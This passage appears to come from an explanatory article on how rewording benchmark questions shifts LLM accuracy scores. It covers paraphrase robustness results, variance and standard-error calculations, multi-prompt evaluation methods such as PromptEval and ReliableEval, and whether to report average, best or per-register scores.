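| Model | Original | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
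| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 46.7% |

Only the two large Llama models change places, and they started 1.7 points apart. The Qwen models keep their order under every paraphrase, including the two pairs separated by only about 3 points. Models swap places more often on individual benchmarks than in the averages, as the correlations imply, because averaging smooths out some of the movement.

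Three of the six models don't consistently lose accuracy, and two of them gain. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. Models may also do better on text that another model wrote.

The study also tested two commercial models. Paraphrasing changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points but lowered GPT-5's by 4.6 to 5.7 points. GPT-5's result is hard to interpret because it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, while the open models lost at most 1.1 points. Each version was run only once, with GPT-5's reasoning set to a minimum, so part of its loss may be unrelated to phrasing.

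Faghih and colleagues have more direct evidence about close models. They looked at 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other. In 40 of these pairs (24%), the more accurate model had a smaller share of questions that it got right in every wording, and the difference was significant in 16 of them. Getting a question right in every wording is harder than getting it right in a typical wording, so this doesn't mean that a reworded benchmark would reverse a quarter of close rankings. But a buyer who needs consistent answers could easily pick the wrong model from such a pair by comparing only accuracy.

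### How much error a single wording adds

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions from a much larger pool, and a model answers 70% of them correctly. Let $p_q$ be its chance of answering question $q$ correctly in a randomly chosen wording. The variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_q(p_q)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[p_q(1-p_q)\big]}_{\text{within questions}} = 0.16 + 0.05.$$

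The between-question part reflects the fact that some questions are harder than others. The within-question part reflects changes in the mark when the wording changes, plus any repeat noise. With $n$ questions and $m$ independently chosen wordings of each, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(0.16 + \frac{0.05}{m}\right)}.$$

With one wording per question, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or 2.0 points. With five wordings, it is $\sqrt{0.17/500}$, or 1.8 points. Using five wordings takes five times as many model calls but adds little precision, because most of the error comes from which questions are in the test. Using the same 2,500 calls on 2,500 different questions, each in one wording, would cut the standard error to 0.9 points.

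*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar rule, due to Miller, for repeating the same prompt. More repeats stop being worthwhile once the average within-question variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between questions. In the example, with a single answer per question, the within-question variance is 0.05, already less than a third of the between-question variance of 0.16.

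The within-question share could be larger than the 24% in this example. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in the same way and found that their edits accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Those figures are upper limits because they include repeat noise, and the edits include typing errors and quotation marks. Even if the within-question share were half, asking each question in five wordings would only lower the standard error from 2.0 to 1.6 points.

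The gain from extra wordings is larger for some purposes than for others:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error, one wording | Standard error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions of this kind | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy on these 500 questions | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| Difference between two similar models | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

The second row leaves out the between-question variance because the questions stay the same. It is the relevant row for judging whether a reworded copy of the benchmark would give the same score. Two independently worded copies would typically differ by about 1.4 points ($\sqrt{2}$ times 1.0), even if they were equally hard.

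The third row assumes that mostly the same questions are hard for both models (a correlation of 0.8 between their values of $p_q$) but that wording affects each model independently. Pairing the models' answers then removes most of the between-question variance, so wording accounts for a larger share of what remains. A lead must be about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level with one wording, and about 2.5 points with five. Using several wordings therefore helps when comparing close models, but a two-point lead on 500 questions would still be weak evidence.

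All of this assumes that rewording helps about as often as it hurts, but a change of register can shift accuracy in one direction. Suppose casual wording lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, close to the loss that Hu and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA. An evaluator who tests only formal questions would overestimate accuracy on casual ones by 4 points on average. Including sampling error, the typical error is 4.5 points with 500 questions and 4.0 with 50,000. Adding questions doesn't remove the shift, and neither does testing five wordings of each question if all five are formal.

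Comparing scores across formally worded versions of a benchmark won't reveal a shift caused by the formal wording, because every version contains it. Detecting the shift requires testing casually worded questions.

This limits how precisely a single score measures absolute accuracy. In the example, a score of 70% suggests that the model gets about 66–74% of similar questions right when they are also phrased similarly. For plain factual questions in standard English, ordinary paraphrasing probably changes that range little. Paraphrasing arithmetic problems can lower accuracy by about 5 points. For slang or clipped queries to a system that searches for documents, the evidence suggests that accuracy drops by several points in most cases. A company whose users write this way shouldn't quote the benchmark score as its expected accuracy.

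### Reading single errors

Researchers often go through a model's wrong answers to find out what it doesn't know. One wording of each question is a poor basis for this, because a model can miss a question that it answers correctly in most wordings, or get one right that it usually misses. These errors cancel out in an average score, but not in a list of wrong answers. For one of the models that Faghih and colleagues tested, the original wording gave the opposite result from most wordings on 23.6% of a benchmark's questions.

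Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?" but "Canberra" to six other wordings. The model has the fact, but a researcher who sees only the first answer may conclude that the fact is missing and add it to the training data. It would be more useful to study why that one wording produces the wrong answer.

Checking doesn't require rewording the whole benchmark. If a model got 150 questions wrong, a researcher can ask those in five more wordings, which takes only 750 model calls. If the model still gets a question wrong every time, missing knowledge becomes a much better explanation. The researcher should also retest a sample of the right answers, since some of them are just as unrepresentative of how the model answers other wordings.

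### Testing with several wordings

The first methods for testing models with more than one wording varied the instruction template. *State of What Art?* argued for such testing in 2024, using about 6.5 million model answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each task's instructions, and a person removed the faulty paraphrases, leaving between 175 and 240 per task on average. The researchers measured how well the rankings of models under different instructions agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 reasoning tasks.

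Some of that disagreement may come from the small samples of 100 questions and from marking the reasoning tasks by exact match. The study also varied the instructions but never the questions. Its more lasting contribution is the idea that the choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used. Models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5, an older Google model, when each had its best instructions, but did worse on average. These results favor the T5 models only for someone who can't choose the instructions.

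Running hundreds of templates on a full benchmark is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to estimate the results from a small sample. With 100 templates and MMLU's 14,000 questions, there are 1.4 million possible combinations. Their method, PromptEval, runs about 2% of them and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the chance that the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$ is

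$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Both can be estimated from a few answers each, because every template applies to many questions and every question appears with several templates.

The output is a distribution of 100 scores instead of a single score. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user without that skill might get. Small samples are enough to estimate the median well, but estimating the extremes takes more data. On MMLU as a whole, the scores of the 15 models they tested varied little between templates, and Llama 3 70B came first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst template averaged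 around 10 points for most models.

The shortcut doesn't directly apply to question wording. A template applies to every question, so an evaluator can use results on one question to predict how the template will work on another. But a wording such as "Which city is Australia's capital?" fits only one question. An evaluator could estimate the effect shared by all wordings in a register, such as casual ones, but would miss any effect specific to a single sentence.

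In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) give a method for estimating how many prompt variations an evaluation needs. They call an evaluation reliable if, with at least 90% probability, its average and variance are each within 0.01 of the values for all possible variations. The evaluator runs a cheap reference model on a large set of variations, such as 100, then draws smaller and smaller subsets to find the smallest size that still meets this standard. The evaluator then tests the other models with that number of variations.

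The answer differs greatly between models. On MMLU, the scores of four of the five models they tested had a standard deviation across prompts of about 1.4 points or less, while the fifth had one of 5.6 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, getting the average within 1 point with 90% probability takes

$$n \geq (1.645\,s)^2$$

variations, where $s$ is the standard deviation in points. That gives 6 variations for a model at 1.4 points and 84 for the one at 5.6.

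An evaluator needs fewer question wordings than templates if each question is worded independently, because a bad wording affects only one question while a bad template affects them all. In the earlier example, the score on a fixed set of 500 questions has a standard deviation of 1.0 point across wordings, so three wordings per question are enough to meet the same target for the average score. Three would not be enough to show how reliably the model answers any one question.

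The model calls are affordable. Lior and colleagues spent $700 on paid model access for three benchmarks, including $420 for their reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, and between $60 and $100 for each of the others. But their variations were mostly mechanical changes to instructions, answer labels and the order of options. When questions are reworded, someone must also check that each new version keeps the original meaning. Five wordings of 500 questions require 2,500 checks, or about 42 hours at one minute each.

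An evaluator who only wants the average can ask each question once, in a wording picked at random from a checked set. This adds no calls, and it is the most precise option for a fixed number of calls. In the example, asking 250 questions in two wordings each would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.7 points. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model is right in every wording still has to repeat questions.

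By late 2026, evaluators had good tools for testing models with several wordings of a question, but using a single wording was still standard. *Brittlebench* comes with software that adds edits and paraphrases to benchmarks in a widely used open-source testing program. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends that benchmarks routinely include paraphrased versions and report the relative drop in performance. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses several rephrasings in a different task, where a judge compares models in pairs. Its method favors sets of judgments with fewer contradictions, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

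### Average, best or worst

An evaluator with several scores has to decide which to publish. The highest is the easiest to misuse because chance can inflate it. If ten reworded copies of a benchmark are equally hard and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the highest will be about 1.5 points above the average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes when test conditions change, especially in small tests. It suggests choosing prompts by their score minus a margin for uncertainty, which favors those that do well consistently. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues for publishing a model's stable performance, averaged over repeated runs, in preference to its peak.

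Developers can choose an instruction template, so it makes sense to report a model's score with the best one. But users phrase their own questions, so a score based on the best wording of each question shows only what the model can do for someone who happens to use that wording.

Worst-case performance across wordings matters when nobody checks the answers and a wrong one has serious consequences. The best way to report it is Reliable@$k$ with a stated $k$.

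For forecasting, the average is the right choice, but it depends on how much weight each register gets. If $w_r$ is the share of users' questions in register $r$ and $a_r$ the model's accuracy on them, the expected accuracy is $\sum_r w_r a_r$. Here is the same model in two services with invented figures:

| Register | Accuracy | Share in a chat service | Share in a search service |
|---|---|---|---|
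| Plain | 74% | 80% | 30% |
| Casual | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| Terse | 66% | 5% | 60% |
| Expected accuracy | | 73.0% | 68.8% |

Most studies weight all their wordings equally, which would give 70% here and would not match the accuracy at either service. Publishing accuracy separately for each register solves this, because readers can weight each score by that register's share of their own logs.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues propose reporting three figures: the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly in at least one. This would be a clear improvement on a single score. For multiple-choice questions, the third figure needs a correction for guessing. Without a breakdown by register, the average would still hide a shift that affects only some users.
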